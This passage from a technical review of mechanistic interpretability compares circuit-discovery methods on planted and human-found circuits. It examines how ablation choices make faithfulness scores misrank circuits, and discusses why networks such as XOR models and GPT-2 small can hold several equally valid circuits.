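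Tan and colleagues' main results use a different ROC curve, built from circuits of ten fixed sizes between 0.1% and 100% of the edges. The sizes come from the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which also covers pretrained models. On this version, EAP-IG has the highest median AUROC and ACDC ranks below two of the new methods described below. Neither version is completely fair. The ten sizes are too coarse for small networks, so in a graph with 110 edges, the three smallest sizes each allow less than one edge. When all thresholds are used, methods that score every edge get one point on the curve per distinct score, while ACDC and SP get at most 16 points from their sweeps. A curve through fewer points usually encloses less area, so this version may understate AUROC for both. ACDC came first despite this disadvantage, which makes its lead more convincing, but SP's low AUROC may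 be partly due to the sweep.

### Newer methods

Both new methods in Tan and colleagues' comparison come from research on graph neural networks, which learn from data made up of nodes and connections. Their own method, Graph Circuit Learning (GCL), trains one such network on models whose circuits are known, then uses it to score the edges of new models. The network receives the clean and corrupted signals and the gradients for each edge. The second method adapts PGExplainer, a tool for explaining graph networks. It trains a separate small network for each transformer to choose edges that preserve the transformer's output.

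With circuits of ten fixed sizes, GCL reached a median AUROC of 0.946 and PGExplainer 0.950, slightly higher than ACDC and plain EAP. But when the methods could return no more edges than the true circuit has, GCL's precision was 0.534 and its recall 0.462, both clearly below ACDC's and EAP's. Tan and colleagues also tested GCL without the connections that let it pass information between related edges. Precision fell from 0.534 to 0.381 and recall from 0.462 to 0.300, but AUROC fell only from 0.946 to 0.926, so the connections would have seemed hardly to matter if judged by AUROC alone.

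Because GCL learns from answer keys, it also raises a concern that doesn't apply to the older methods. Tan and colleagues made sure that no test model had the same program or circuit as a training model, but all the models came from the same training procedure, which pushes components outside the circuit towards having no effect. GCL may have learned to recognise components that this procedure has silenced, which would be of little use on a language model. Tan and colleagues limit their conclusions to planted circuits.

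Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, take a different approach with a method called CircuitLasso. It records the activity of each component on many prompts and uses linear regression to predict later components from earlier ones, with a penalty that sets weak connections to zero. It doesn't ablate anything or compute gradients through the model. They tested it on the original 16 InterpBench models and the IOI model and counted the wrong edges in each returned circuit, adding false edges and missed ones together:

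| Method | Mean number of wrong edges | Mean running time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| CircuitLasso, linear | 3.16 | 16.3 |
| EAP-IG | 2.98 | 49.1 |
| EAP | 3.61 | 33.7 |

A slower version that allows nonlinear relationships averaged 2.84 wrong edges. The differences between the methods are small. The linear version made the same number of errors as EAP-IG on 11 of the 16 models and differed by at most one edge on the rest. Yin and colleagues claim only that their method is comparable to EAP-IG and faster. Plain EAP was again the weakest, but it averaged less than one wrong edge more than EAP-IG on the same models where its AUROC was so poor.

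Counting wrong edges has the opposite bias to AUROC, because it favors methods that return few edges. In the invented network, the method that found 8 of the 10 true edges made 14 errors, 12 false edges and 2 missed ones. A method that returned nothing would make only 10 errors. Missed edges made up 81% of linear CircuitLasso's errors in this comparison, 75% of EAP-IG's and 72% of EAP's. Some of these may not be real errors, because InterpBench's answer key includes at least one node that has no effect.

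Surprisingly, a method based only on correlations does as well as methods that measure or estimate causal effects. Planted models may make this unusually easy because each performs a single task and its spare components have little effect, so there may be few misleading correlations. In a language model, components can vary together because certain words tend to appear together, even if neither component affects the other. When Yin and colleagues applied CircuitLasso to GPT-2 small, it linked a feature for words ending in "-self" to one for hunger and thirst, a link they describe as spurious.

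Other new methods have been tested mainly against human-found circuits. *IBCircuit (2026)* learns which components to keep by limiting how much information can pass through them. In GPT-2 small, its node scores were better than those of earlier methods on IOI but worse than ACDC's on Greater-Than. These results are weak evidence of which method is more accurate, because they cover only two tasks and the human-found circuits may be incomplete.

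In *MechRL*, Khadka (2026) trained an agent by reinforcement learning to remove edges from GPT-2 small while preserving its behaviour, then applied it without further training to seven new behaviours. Six of these had published circuits. The agent recovered every published component for four of them, 11 of 12 for subject–verb agreement and 7 of 8 for acronyms. These figures measure recall, without a matching measure of precision. For one simple logic task, the agent recovered all five published components in a circuit of 1,175 edges. GPT-2 small has only 156 attention heads and MLP layers, so a circuit that large could include most of them, which would make the five easy to recover.

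## Checking whether faithfulness scores prefer the right circuit

An AUROC requires an answer key, which pretrained language models lack, so researchers who study them usually have to rely on faithfulness. Researchers can use planted circuits to test both the discovery methods and the faithfulness score. If one circuit is known to be better than another, the score should rank it higher.

### How ablation choices change the score

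Faithfulness scores depend heavily on the details of the ablation, as Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) found in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*. They list six choices an experimenter must make, including whether to ablate nodes or edges, what to replace their signals with, and whether to ablate them at every token position. Among seven earlier circuit studies, no two made the same six choices.

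They varied these choices for the IOI circuit that Wang and colleagues found by hand. The published figure of 87% comes from mean-ablating attention heads outside the circuit, at the token positions the circuit specifies. Ablating edges instead raised the median well above 100%, which means the isolated circuit favoured the correct name more strongly than the full model does. Resampling instead of mean-ablating lowered the score, as did ablating every token position. The score rose with the number of prompts used to calculate the means and was higher for sentences in which the repeated name came first.

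The faithfulness score also depends on whether the percentage is calculated before or after averaging over prompts. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences over all prompts and then calculated a percentage. Miller and colleagues also calculated a percentage for each prompt and averaged those, which gave a much higher figure. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Averaging the logit differences first gives 2/2.25, or 89%. Calculating the percentages first gives 75% and 200%, which average to 138%.

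Some prompts scored tens of thousands of percent, which can happen when the full model's difference on a prompt is close to zero. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) argues that such values are an artefact of the metric and don't indicate major defects in the circuit. That seems right for the extremes, but scores for the middle half of the prompts also spanned up to 50 percentage points, which a few near-zero denominators can't explain. The circuit matches the model much better on average than it does on individual prompts.

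Miller and colleagues conclude that the type of ablation partly determines which task is being studied. Zero ablation is the right way to investigate how GPT-2 small comes to output a name at all, because it also removes the information that a name should come next. Mean ablation isolates how the model selects the correct name, given that it will output one.

Miller and colleagues' clearest example is `frac_prevs`, where the connection that carries positions matters under zero ablation but not under resampling. When they removed this connection from the circuit Conmy and colleagues had treated as correct, and made every search method ablate edges, ACDC, subnetwork probing and a gradient-based method called head importance scoring all recovered the resulting circuit perfectly.

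In this example, the two ablations test different things, and both results make sense. But this argument doesn't apply to everything Miller and colleagues found. Changing the order of averaging or the number of prompts used to compute a mean doesn't change the task, so a score that depends on either has a measurement problem.

### Looking for the worst prompts

uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, searched for inputs on which human-found circuits fail. For each of three tasks, they combined 1,000 prompts with 1,000 corrupted prompts and measured the KL divergence between the full model and the circuit on all million pairs:

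| Task | Mean | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Python documentation | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Greater-Than | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

Some of the circuit's worst failures occur on ordinary prompts. In one prompt, Justin gives Erica a kiss. The full model correctly predicts "Erica", but the circuit predicts "them" when the replacement signals come from a sentence about a drink in a garden. Kisses and necklaces appear in six of the ten worst IOI pairs, and uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that components outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. The other four pairs involve basketballs, so romance can't be the whole explanation.

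The choice of corrupted prompts strongly affected the divergence. In the original IOI dataset, a prompt and its corrupted version mention the same object and place, but uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso let the object and place differ. Restoring the original pairing reduced the mean divergence from 5.15 to 0.59 on IOI and from 2.09 to 0.08 on Greater-Than, so most of the average divergence came from the replacement signals. The worst IOI pair was still 15 standard deviations above the mean.

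### Comparing circuits of equal size

A score that changes with the ablation could still be useful if it ranked circuits correctly. Geng and colleagues tested whether faithfulness scores do this on ten InterpBench models and on four tasks with human-found circuits. Three of those tasks (IOI, Greater-Than and completing three-letter acronyms) use GPT-2 small, and the fourth, the documentation task, uses a four-layer model.

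Each edited circuit was made by swapping components of the planted or human-found circuit for components outside it, from a single component up to 75% of the circuit. All the edited circuits were the same size as the original, so none could score higher just by being larger. Most tasks had 180 edited circuits, which make 16,110 pairs.

Each circuit got two scores, faithfulness $F$ and held-out agreement $Q$. $F$ is minus the average KL divergence from the full model on 100 validation prompts, with resampling, mean or zero ablation outside the circuit. $Q$ is the share of the circuit's answers that match the full model's on 100 separate test prompts. $Q$ always uses resampling, with replacement signals from three other prompts for each test prompt. On Greater-Than, $Q$ instead counts any valid later year as correct.

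If circuit $B$ has the higher $Q$ and circuit $W$ the lower, faithfulness *misranks* the pair when

$$Q(B) > Q(W) \quad \text{but} \quad F(W) > F(B).$$

Ties don't count as misranking. A score that ordered circuits at random would misrank about half of the pairs, or fewer if there were many ties.

Geng and colleagues had to convert InterpBench's answer keys before comparing edges, because planted nodes can send useful signals along edges that the keys omit. They kept every outgoing edge of each circuit node and accepted a conversion only if it gave the same answers as the node-based circuit under all three ablations. The converted circuits have 72 to 587 edges, 6 to 20 times as many as the keys list. Many of these edges may carry no useful signal, so swapping one may change very little. In the largest circuit, one swap lowered $Q$ from 99.93% to an average of 99.92%.

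### How often faithfulness misranks circuits

The table below covers pairs of edited circuits. The percentages are the lowest and highest misranking rates across tasks. The loss is the median difference in $Q$, in percentage points, between the two circuits in a misranked pair.

| Ablation used for $F$ | Planted circuits: misranked | Loss | Human-found circuits: misranked | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
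| Resampling | 0.7–16.3% | 0.52 | 4.4–7.8% | 1.00 |
| Mean | 1.1–21.6% | 1.54 | 6.2–24.7% | 3.00 |
| Zero | 8.4–70.2% | 13.67 | 18.6–53.4% | 14.11 |

This test didn't use a discovery method, so a better search couldn't have prevented the misrankings. Zero ablation did worst. On two of the planted models it misranked 70% of pairs, which is worse than chance.

Over all the tasks, resampling misranked about 3% of pairs in the planted models and 6% in the others, while zero ablation misranked about a third in both groups. Most of resampling's mistakes were small, but the loss was at least 5 points in 1,138 of its 4,787 misranked pairs in the planted models and in 333 of 2,879 in the others.

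Comparing a planted circuit with its edited versions more directly tests whether the score identifies the true circuit. With resampling, faithfulness misranked 50 of these 1,769 pairs, and the loss never reached 5 points. With zero ablation, it misranked 539, and in one model the average loss from those mistakes was 61 points.

Changing the formula for the faithfulness score didn't solve the problem. Across all 14 tasks under resampling, KL divergence misranked 3.7% of pairs of edited circuits, the logit difference misranked 6.1%, and the difference in probabilities misranked 5.2%.

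### Is the "better" circuit really better?

These results depend on $Q$, which measures whether a circuit gives the same answers as the model, not how much it overlaps with the planted circuit. EAP-IG's circuits had an average $Q$ at least as high as the planted circuit's in all ten InterpBench models. In one of them, EAP-IG's circuits averaged 100% and the planted circuit scored 97.78%, so by this measure the circuit that the experimenters built into the model describes it less well than the ones EAP-IG found.

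More likely, the converted circuits contain edges that do little, so a method allowed the same number of edges can replace them with edges from outside the planted circuit that make small contributions. In another model, circuits with three-quarters of their edges replaced still had an average $Q$ of 90%. The human-found circuit for the documentation task matched only 34% of the model's answers, and three of the four discovery methods beat it on average.

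Geng and colleagues acknowledge that a circuit can match the model's outputs without recovering its mechanism. Their planted models would let them test this more directly, because they know how many components of each edited circuit differ from the original. They could check whether faithfulness falls as that number rises.

$Q$ also uses resampling. If it had used zero ablation instead, resampling might have looked like the unreliable method. There is some reason to trust resampling more for the planted models, because their training relied on it and could leave nodes dependent on constants that zero ablation removes. That reason doesn't apply to GPT-2 small. Misranking is rarest when both scores use resampling, which is also the fairest comparison.

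Even then, the two scores measure different things, because $Q$ depends only on the top answer. In the ten worst Greater-Than cases that uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso found, the divergence was above 5 but the circuit's top answer matched the model's. If one circuit matches the model's probabilities better and another matches slightly more of its top answers, it isn't obvious which circuit is better.

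A circuit can also score high on answer agreement while failing to reproduce most of the model's errors. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) separated the IOI prompts that GPT-2 small gets right from those it gets wrong. Under mean ablation, the circuits tested reproduced 97.3% to 99.5% of the model's correct answers but only 11.4% to 41.7% of its errors. The model made 225 errors on 26,000 test prompts, so a circuit that reproduced none of them could still agree with the model more than 99% of the time.

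Finally, some of the misranking may be noise. On IOI, $Q$ is computed from 300 answers, so one changed answer moves it by 0.33 points. In all eight cases where resampling misranked the original IOI circuit against an edited one, the two circuits' $Q$ differed by a single answer. A new set of test prompts could easily reverse that order. Measuring $Q$ on two sets of prompts would show how often it ranks the same two circuits differently, which is the natural baseline for the misranking rates.

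### Misranking among discovered circuits

Geng and colleagues then ran four discovery methods on every task, 30 times each with different prompts. They took a circuit of the original's size from each run, which gave 1,680 circuits, and compared distinct circuits from the same method. With resampling, they found:

| Method | Human-found tasks: misranked | Mean loss | Planted models: misranked | Mean loss |
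|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 1.82 | 7.2% | 0.32 |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.10 | 2.5% | 0.11 |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.87 | 8.4% | 0.34 |
| Edge SP | 13.2% | 1.96 | 16.2% | 0.12 |

The rates for the human-found tasks are two to four times as high as for edited circuits, probably largely because a method's outputs often perform almost equally well, and small differences are easy to misrank. The median loss on these tasks was 0.67 points, and only 36 of 959 misranked pairs had a loss of 5 points or more. In the planted models, the median loss was 0.11 points.

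A low misranking rate isn't necessarily a good sign either. EAP-IG's circuits had a $Q$ of 100%, or close to it, in most of the planted models, so many pairs were tied and couldn't be misranked.

When someone chooses between two finished circuits, a typical mistake under resampling does little harm. Geng and colleagues warn that the score could do more harm when it guides the search itself, as it does in ACDC. Their experiments compare only finished circuits, so they don't show how much such errors add up during a search.

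### Context distortion

Ablating the components outside a circuit changes the inputs to the components inside it, which Geng and colleagues call *context distortion*. A circuit that happens to keep working with the replacement signals can then score higher than one that reproduces the model's behaviour better.

Replacement signals from real prompts can also distort the context. Miller and colleagues give an example from the language model Pythia 2.8B, where a circuit helps recall which of three sports an athlete plays. Under resampling, the circuit was never right, though guessing would be right a third of the time. The replacement signals came from prompts about athletes in other sports, so they pushed the model towards a wrong answer.

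To test their explanation, Geng and colleagues took 100 misranked pairs of circuits and undid part of the ablation. They chose pairs that faithfulness misranked on both the validation and the test prompts, with a loss of at least 0.5 points. Half came from planted models and half from the human-found tasks. For each pair, the procedure was as follows:

1. Group the edges outside the circuits by the node that receives them.
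2. Choose 80% of the groups at random, and give their edges the signals they carry when the full model runs on the same prompt. Leave the other replacements and both circuits unchanged.
3. Check whether faithfulness now ranks the pair correctly on the validation prompts. Make ten attempts.
4. Repeat with 40%, 20%, 10% and 5% of the groups, choosing from within the first set that worked at the previous level, or from all the groups if none did.
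5. Test every successful set on the test prompts.

This corrected the ranking on both sets of prompts in 96 of the 100 cases, including 49 of the 50 that had used resampling. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the groups was enough, typically the inputs to a single node.

The experiment shows that the ranking depends on the replacement signals, but it has no control for how easily a ranking can change. The search made up to 50 attempts per pair, and two circuits with similar scores might swap places under many kinds of disturbance. The test prompts guard against replacement signals that work only on particular sentences, but they don't rule out that the ranking was easy to change. Running the same search on correctly ranked pairs would show how often it reverses a correct ranking.

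Besides repairing the context, restoration can fill a gap in the better circuit, because some of the restored edges may belong to the worse circuit and be missing from the better one. The original problem could therefore have been a missing component. Geng and colleagues accept that restored signals may supply information the circuit wouldn't compute on its own.

Zhang and colleagues did include a random control in a related experiment. They added 63 combinations of attention head and token position to the IOI circuit found by human researchers, choosing them to reproduce more of the model's errors. On new prompts, the share of errors reproduced rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.41 points. Matched random additions did less well. In this case, the original circuit had left out specific heads that affect the answer, which suggests that some of what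 looks like context belongs in the circuit.

Two other papers give evidence that altering a network's internal signals can produce the right answer through the wrong mechanism. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, distinguish harmless changes to a network's internal state from "pernicious" ones, which can activate pathways that the network doesn't use on ordinary inputs. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted such pathways in four pretrained models, from GPT-2 small to Qwen2.5-7B. The planted pathways are inactive on every benchmark prompt and respond only when an intervention pushes a later layer outside its normal range. Liu and Chen then switched them off to identify which interventions had succeeded only because of them.

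Distributed alignment search learns which direction in a model's activations to swap to change the model's answer. In a test where the model chooses between "he" and "she", 81% to 100% of the method's successes got most of their effect from the planted pathways. These figures leave out the best-hidden type of pathway, which keeps every neuron within its normal range.

The plants show that this can happen, but not how often. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their normal range. In unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did in one test on subject–verb agreement, where Liu and Chen had excluded the directions most likely to carry the real signal from the search. This check can miss the best-hidden type of pathway, so the true figures could be higher.

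## When more than one circuit is correct

Scoring a method against a planted circuit assumes that only one circuit in the network can produce the behaviour. If another circuit can also produce it, a method that finds that circuit loses points for a correct result.

### Two ways to compute XOR

The function XOR ("exclusive or") is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Code true as 1 and false as 0, and take a network with four hidden units:

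$$h_1 = \max(0,\, x_1 - x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\, x_2 - x_1),$$

$$h_3 = x_1 + x_2, \qquad h_4 = \max(0,\, x_1 + x_2 - 1).$$

The network outputs "true" if $h_1 + h_2 + h_3 - 2h_4$ is greater than 0.5.

| Inputs | $h_1 + h_2$ | $h_3 - 2h_4$ | Sum | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | False |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | True |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | True |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | False |

The units $h_1$ and $h_2$ each check whether one input is true and the other is false. The units $h_3$ and $h_4$ count the true inputs and cancel the count if there are two. Either pair gives the right answers when the other pair is zero, so the behaviour is *overdetermined*, meaning that several pathways are each sufficient for it.

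Ablation can be misleading in such a network. Zeroing $h_1$, $h_2$ or $h_3$ alone changes no answers. Only zeroing $h_4$ does, although $h_4$ can't compute XOR by itself. A greedy search like ACDC's, which removes each unit it can without harming performance, returns $h_3$ and $h_4$ if it tries $h_1$ first, and $h_1$ and $h_2$ if it tries $h_3$ first. If an experimenter had planted $h_1$ and $h_2$, a method that returned $h_3$ and $h_4$ would have a precision and recall of zero on the hidden units, even though that pair computes XOR perfectly.

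Statisticians call a model *identifiable* if the data and the modelling assumptions allow only one set of parameters. Similarly, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, call an explanation of a neural network identifiable if it is the only one that meets the criteria in use. XOR is not identifiable here if the criterion is correct output under zero ablation, because 6 of the 16 subsets of hidden units meet it.

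Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help choose between the two pairs, because they are the same size. It is also hard to show that a circuit is the smallest. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) points out that a circuit can fail when an experimenter removes any single part, yet still work when they remove several parts that cancel each other out.

### Listing every explanation

Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR. It was small enough for them to list every circuit and run each one as a separate network. They found 85 that made no mistakes.

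They then looked for ways to interpret each circuit as a series of logic gates. They worked forward through the layers and listed every way to divide a neuron's activations into 0s and 1s that made the neuron a consistent gate acting on the neurons before it. This produced 45,543 interpretations, an average of about 536 per circuit.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two algorithms that build XOR out of simpler gates. They tried mapping the gates to different groups of neurons and measured interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) for each mapping. 159 mappings had perfect IIA, including some for each algorithm. Researchers also aim for perfect IIA when they plant a circuit by training, but here it did not identify a single algorithm or location.

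These counts probably overstate how many different mechanisms the network has. Méloux and colleagues didn't exclude circuits that could be made smaller, so some of the 85 may be the same circuit with unnecessary components added, as four of the six in the example above are. XOR also has only four possible inputs, apart from the noise added in training, so there are few inputs on which a circuit could fail. Still, Méloux and colleagues report that choosing the sparsest circuit didn't single out one explanation in their experiments.

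As the width of the hidden layers rose from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings from 8 to 3,700. The circuit figures are lower bounds, because the search covered only circuits that leave out more than 30% of the network. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one perfect mapping.

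Training a network to compute several logic gates at once instead reduced the number of explanations, which fell as the number of gates rose to four and did not change significantly after that. Méloux and colleagues had expected a decrease because a network trained on more tasks has less spare capacity for each one. This suggests that a planted model with a single task is especially likely to contain alternative circuits, unless its training removes them.

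To try more complex data, Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s. They couldn't list all of its circuits, so they searched only the last part, which has layers of 3, 3, 3 and 1 neurons, and found 3,209 valid circuits. Any valid circuit in the earlier layers could continue into any of these, so the full network has at least 3,209 valid circuits if it has any. This shows that the problem isn't limited to logic gates, though the part they searched was larger than the XOR network by only one input.

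Networks that behave identically can also differ in how many units they need. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) trained 30 recurrent networks to track whether a binary sequence contained an odd number of 1s, a task equivalent to repeated XOR. All 30 reached 100% accuracy. The smallest set of hidden units that carried the answer in more than 90% of swaps had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen, and four in the remaining network.

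### Low-overlap circuits in GPT-2

In a language model, it is possible to list every correct circuit only within a small group of components. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) tested all 4,096 subsets of groups of 12 neurons in three models with up to 1.7 billion parameters. The questions took two steps, such as one about *The Lion King* with the intermediate step "Simba" and the answer "Scar". Replacing the neurons' values with those from a question about the intermediate step made the model prefer "Simba". In 17 of the 28 cases where replacing the values of all 12 neurons changed the answer, replacing those of either of two subsets with no neurons in common was enough to change it.

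Disturbing either subset is enough to change the answer. This differs from the overdetermination in the XOR network, where disabling one pair has no effect. So an experiment in which disturbing one group of neurons changes an answer can't show that no other group could change it.

Researchers can look for alternatives among larger circuits by finding one circuit, then searching for another that avoids it. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, did this for IOI in GPT-2 small. They required circuits to work with every other edge set to zero, and added a penalty for reusing edges in each new search. Two of the resulting circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, chose the right name on every prompt. They shared 96 edges, or 4.1% of the distinct edges in the two circuits. Two random circuits of those sizes would share about 46. On eight other benchmarks, the overlap was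 between 5% and 11%.

Chen and colleagues' own results cast doubt on their conclusion that the model has several distinct mechanisms for the task, all of which, unlike backup heads, are active in normal operation. When they removed the 1,158-edge circuit, accuracy fell to 46%, although 93% of the other circuit's edges were still in place. If the two circuits were independent, removing one would have left the other working. Their search rewarded circuits whose removal stops the behaviour, so it may have favoured a few edges that both circuits need.

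The circuits also have more in common than the overlap suggests. Across 20 searches, 7,382 edges appeared in at least one circuit, and 11 appeared in every circuit. Chance would produce none of the latter. With only those 11 edges, the model chose the right name more than 90% of the time.

Chen and colleagues then reduced these 11 edges to three, which form a path from the input through the first MLP and one late attention head to the output. With only this path, the model was right 86.7% of the time. The head is one of the two that Wang and colleagues classed as negative name movers, which lower the correct name's logit in the intact model. With its query and key inputs set to zero, the head probably attends to all positions equally. It would then lower the repeated name's logit about twice as much as the other name's, because the repeated name appears twice, and so favour the right answer.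 If this explanation is correct, the three-edge circuit is faithful only because ablation has changed what the head does.

Chen and colleagues also prove that, under simplifying assumptions, a large network must contain many faithful circuits with little overlap. The number of possible circuits grows so fast with the number of edges that many of them produce nearly the same output. This explains why a search can keep finding alternatives. However, a set of edges whose contributions happen to add up to the right output isn't necessarily a mechanism the model uses.

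### One mechanism with interchangeable parts

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion using a copying task. The model sees a sequence of words, then some unrelated words, then the start of the sequence again, and must continue it. The researchers divided the vocabulary into four bands by word frequency in the training data. They ran ACDC three times on each band and on a mixture of all four, in five Pythia models.

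The resulting 75 circuits varied. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of the edges found for a band appeared in all three runs. But edges found for only one band improved accuracy on other bands 81% to 97% as much as on that band. In the four larger models, the edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered almost all of the full circuits' accuracy. The researchers infer that the circuits are different samples of one mechanism. When several edges are individually dispensable, small differences in the data determine which ones ACDC keeps.

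To check that they could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers on two rules. The first token determined whether the model had to copy a word from the prompt or look up the answer in a memorized table. Before searching for circuits, the researchers confirmed by ablation that the two rules used different components in six models. In these models, circuits for different rules overlapped by 21%, compared with 79% for repeated runs on the same rule, and edges specific to one rule didn't help with the other. This control makes the result on copying more convincing, although the researchers didn't test whether ACDC recovered particular planted edges.

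### Sampling and wording

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* separates differences that come from sampling from those that come from wording. To measure the effect of sampling, the researchers ran discovery on four sets of 1,000 prompts drawn from the same pool of about 10,000. They attribute part of the variation to EAP-IG, which gives the gradient at every step from the corrupted input to the clean one equal weight, even if the signal on the edge barely changes in some of the steps. Their method, CEAP, weights each gradient by the change in that step:

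$$\sum_{k=0}^{m-1} \left(z_u^{k+1} - z_u^{k}\right)^{\top} \nabla_v^{k},$$

where $z_u^k$ is the output of node $u$ at step $k$ and $\nabla_v^k$ is the gradient of the task metric with respect to the input of node $v$. CEAP's circuits were about as faithful as EAP-IG's and overlapped as much or more across the four sets.

A better score didn't remove the differences caused by wording. When the researchers found a separate circuit for each subject–verb agreement prompt in GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two groups by sentence template, with substantial overlap within each group and almost no shared edges between them. Transformers trained to have mostly zero weights also used different circuits for different templates. A circuit averaged over several templates may therefore be a mixture that doesn't fully describe how the model handles any of them.

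Chen and colleagues found something similar on IOI. When they searched on each order of the names separately, they found circuits that avoided the three-edge path and were still more than 80% accurate, but they couldn't find one when both orders were mixed together.

### Where the studies disagree

In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) disputes the idea that differing circuits are interchangeable. He ran circuit discovery on IOI in GPT-2 small under thousands of combinations of reasonable settings. The median pair of circuits shared 4% of their edges. The circuits also tended to succeed on different prompts, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.015 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

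Many of Mahale's circuits were hardly valid explanations, because about a third had only ten edges and average accuracy was as low as 51% at some sizes. But kappa stayed below 0.05 even at sizes where accuracy reached 95%.

The agreement between circuits in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* seems to contradict this, but it could be about as high if their mistakes were unrelated. Pairs of circuits were both right or both wrong on 78% to 93% of examples. The circuits were right 88% to 96% of the time on average, and two circuits with such accuracies would agree on about 79% to 92% of examples by chance. Neither study therefore shows that different circuits make the same mistakes. The stronger evidence for a single mechanism is that edges found for one band also help on the others.

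Some of the disagreement comes from what each study requires of a circuit. Chen and colleagues mainly required a circuit to give the right name under zero ablation, while the copying study required it to match the model's whole probability distribution under resampling. Chen and colleagues used another discovery method to test how much this choice matters. On IOI, the least similar pair of circuits overlapped by 34% when the method had to match the whole distribution, but only 6% when it was trained on the task alone.

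How similar circuits are also depends on their level of detail. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that circuits made of whole components are similar across examples, but also across tasks, because they mostly contain the same MLP layers. Circuits made of individual neurons are specific to a task but vary between examples.

These results are consistent with a model that uses a common core of edges for one kind of sentence and sometimes a different core for another kind, while the other edges found vary from search to search. None of the studies establishes that a language model has two complete, independent circuits for the same prompt.

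### Making sure the planted circuit is the only one

Chen and colleagues object that benchmarks based on Tracr, including InterpBench, assume a single correct mechanism. This assumption is hardly a problem for a compiled Tracr model, because the parts outside the program compute nothing. For a trained model, the experimenter needs to show that no other circuit in it produces the same behavior as the planted one.

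The experimenter can disable the planted circuit, both by resampling and by zeroing it, and confirm that the behaviour disappears. Zeroing may also activate backup components that resampling leaves inactive. The experimenter can then replace the values of nodes outside the circuit with their values from other inputs, separately and together, and confirm that nothing changes. In the XOR network, zeroing $h_3$ and $h_4$ has no effect, but running the network on (0, 0) with the value of $h_3$ from (1, 0) changes the output to "true". The experimenter can also forbid the planted edges and search for another faithful circuit, as Chen and colleagues did with the three-edge path. Finding one would show that the answer key is incomplete, though a failed search wouldn't prove that no alternative exists.

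Strict training removes many alternative routes but is less effective against alternative edges, which it never tests separately. Removing the alternatives makes the answer key more reliable but the model less natural. GPT-2 small, for example, has backup heads, so a method that does well on models without redundancy might still handle redundancy badly. Planting two complete routes would test this by showing whether a method returns one route, both, or an unusable mixture.

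### Accepting more than one answer

If a network has several known circuits, researchers can compare a method's result with each of them and keep the best score. In the XOR network, either pair would then get full marks. But a method that returned $h_1$ and $h_3$, one unit from each pair, would still get a precision and recall of 50%, even though those two units give the wrong answer when both inputs are true. Researchers therefore also need to check that the returned circuit works. They should not accept every subgraph with the right outputs as a correct circuit, because some produce those outputs by coincidence. The held-out agreement score that Geng and colleagues used has the same weakness.

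Richer interventions can reduce the number of valid explanations. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for all of the network's internal states and to justify leaving out any component. If we require that swapping an omitted unit in the XOR network never changes the output, the five smaller circuits fail and only the full set of four units passes. The explanation is then unique, but the circuit is no longer small. In a language model, where many components have slight effects, a circuit that meets the same requirement might include most of the model.

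Researchers can also report a family of circuits instead of one. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a discovered circuit as an estimate from a sample. They recommend repeating discovery on resampled data and reporting how much the result changes. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* recommends running discovery at least three times and keeping the edges that appear in most runs. This works well if the runs differ only in minor edges, but if they alternate between two separate routes, as a search of the XOR network could, a majority vote would keep the more frequent route and drop the other.

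*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* presents a way to test whether two models use the same algorithm without first identifying it. The procedure makes variants of each model by altering components outside its circuit. The two models count as equivalent if the variants' internal representations are no closer to those of the model they came from than to those of the other model.

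The researchers tested this on six hand-written programs that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10. Four of the programs sort the list and two count duplicates. The equivalence score was high for models trained on the same program. It averaged 0.43 between different sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting. A benchmark could use such a score to credit an equivalent algorithm. However, the score compares whole models, so it would need adapting to compare two circuits inside one model.

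### Whether uniqueness matters

Méloux and colleagues also consider the reply that an explanation doesn't have to be unique. Physicists can describe the same motion with Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics, which assume different entities but make the same predictions. On this pragmatic view, a circuit is good enough if it helps people predict or control the model. Defenders of distributed alignment search made a similar argument when critics showed that its interventions could work through dormant pathways.

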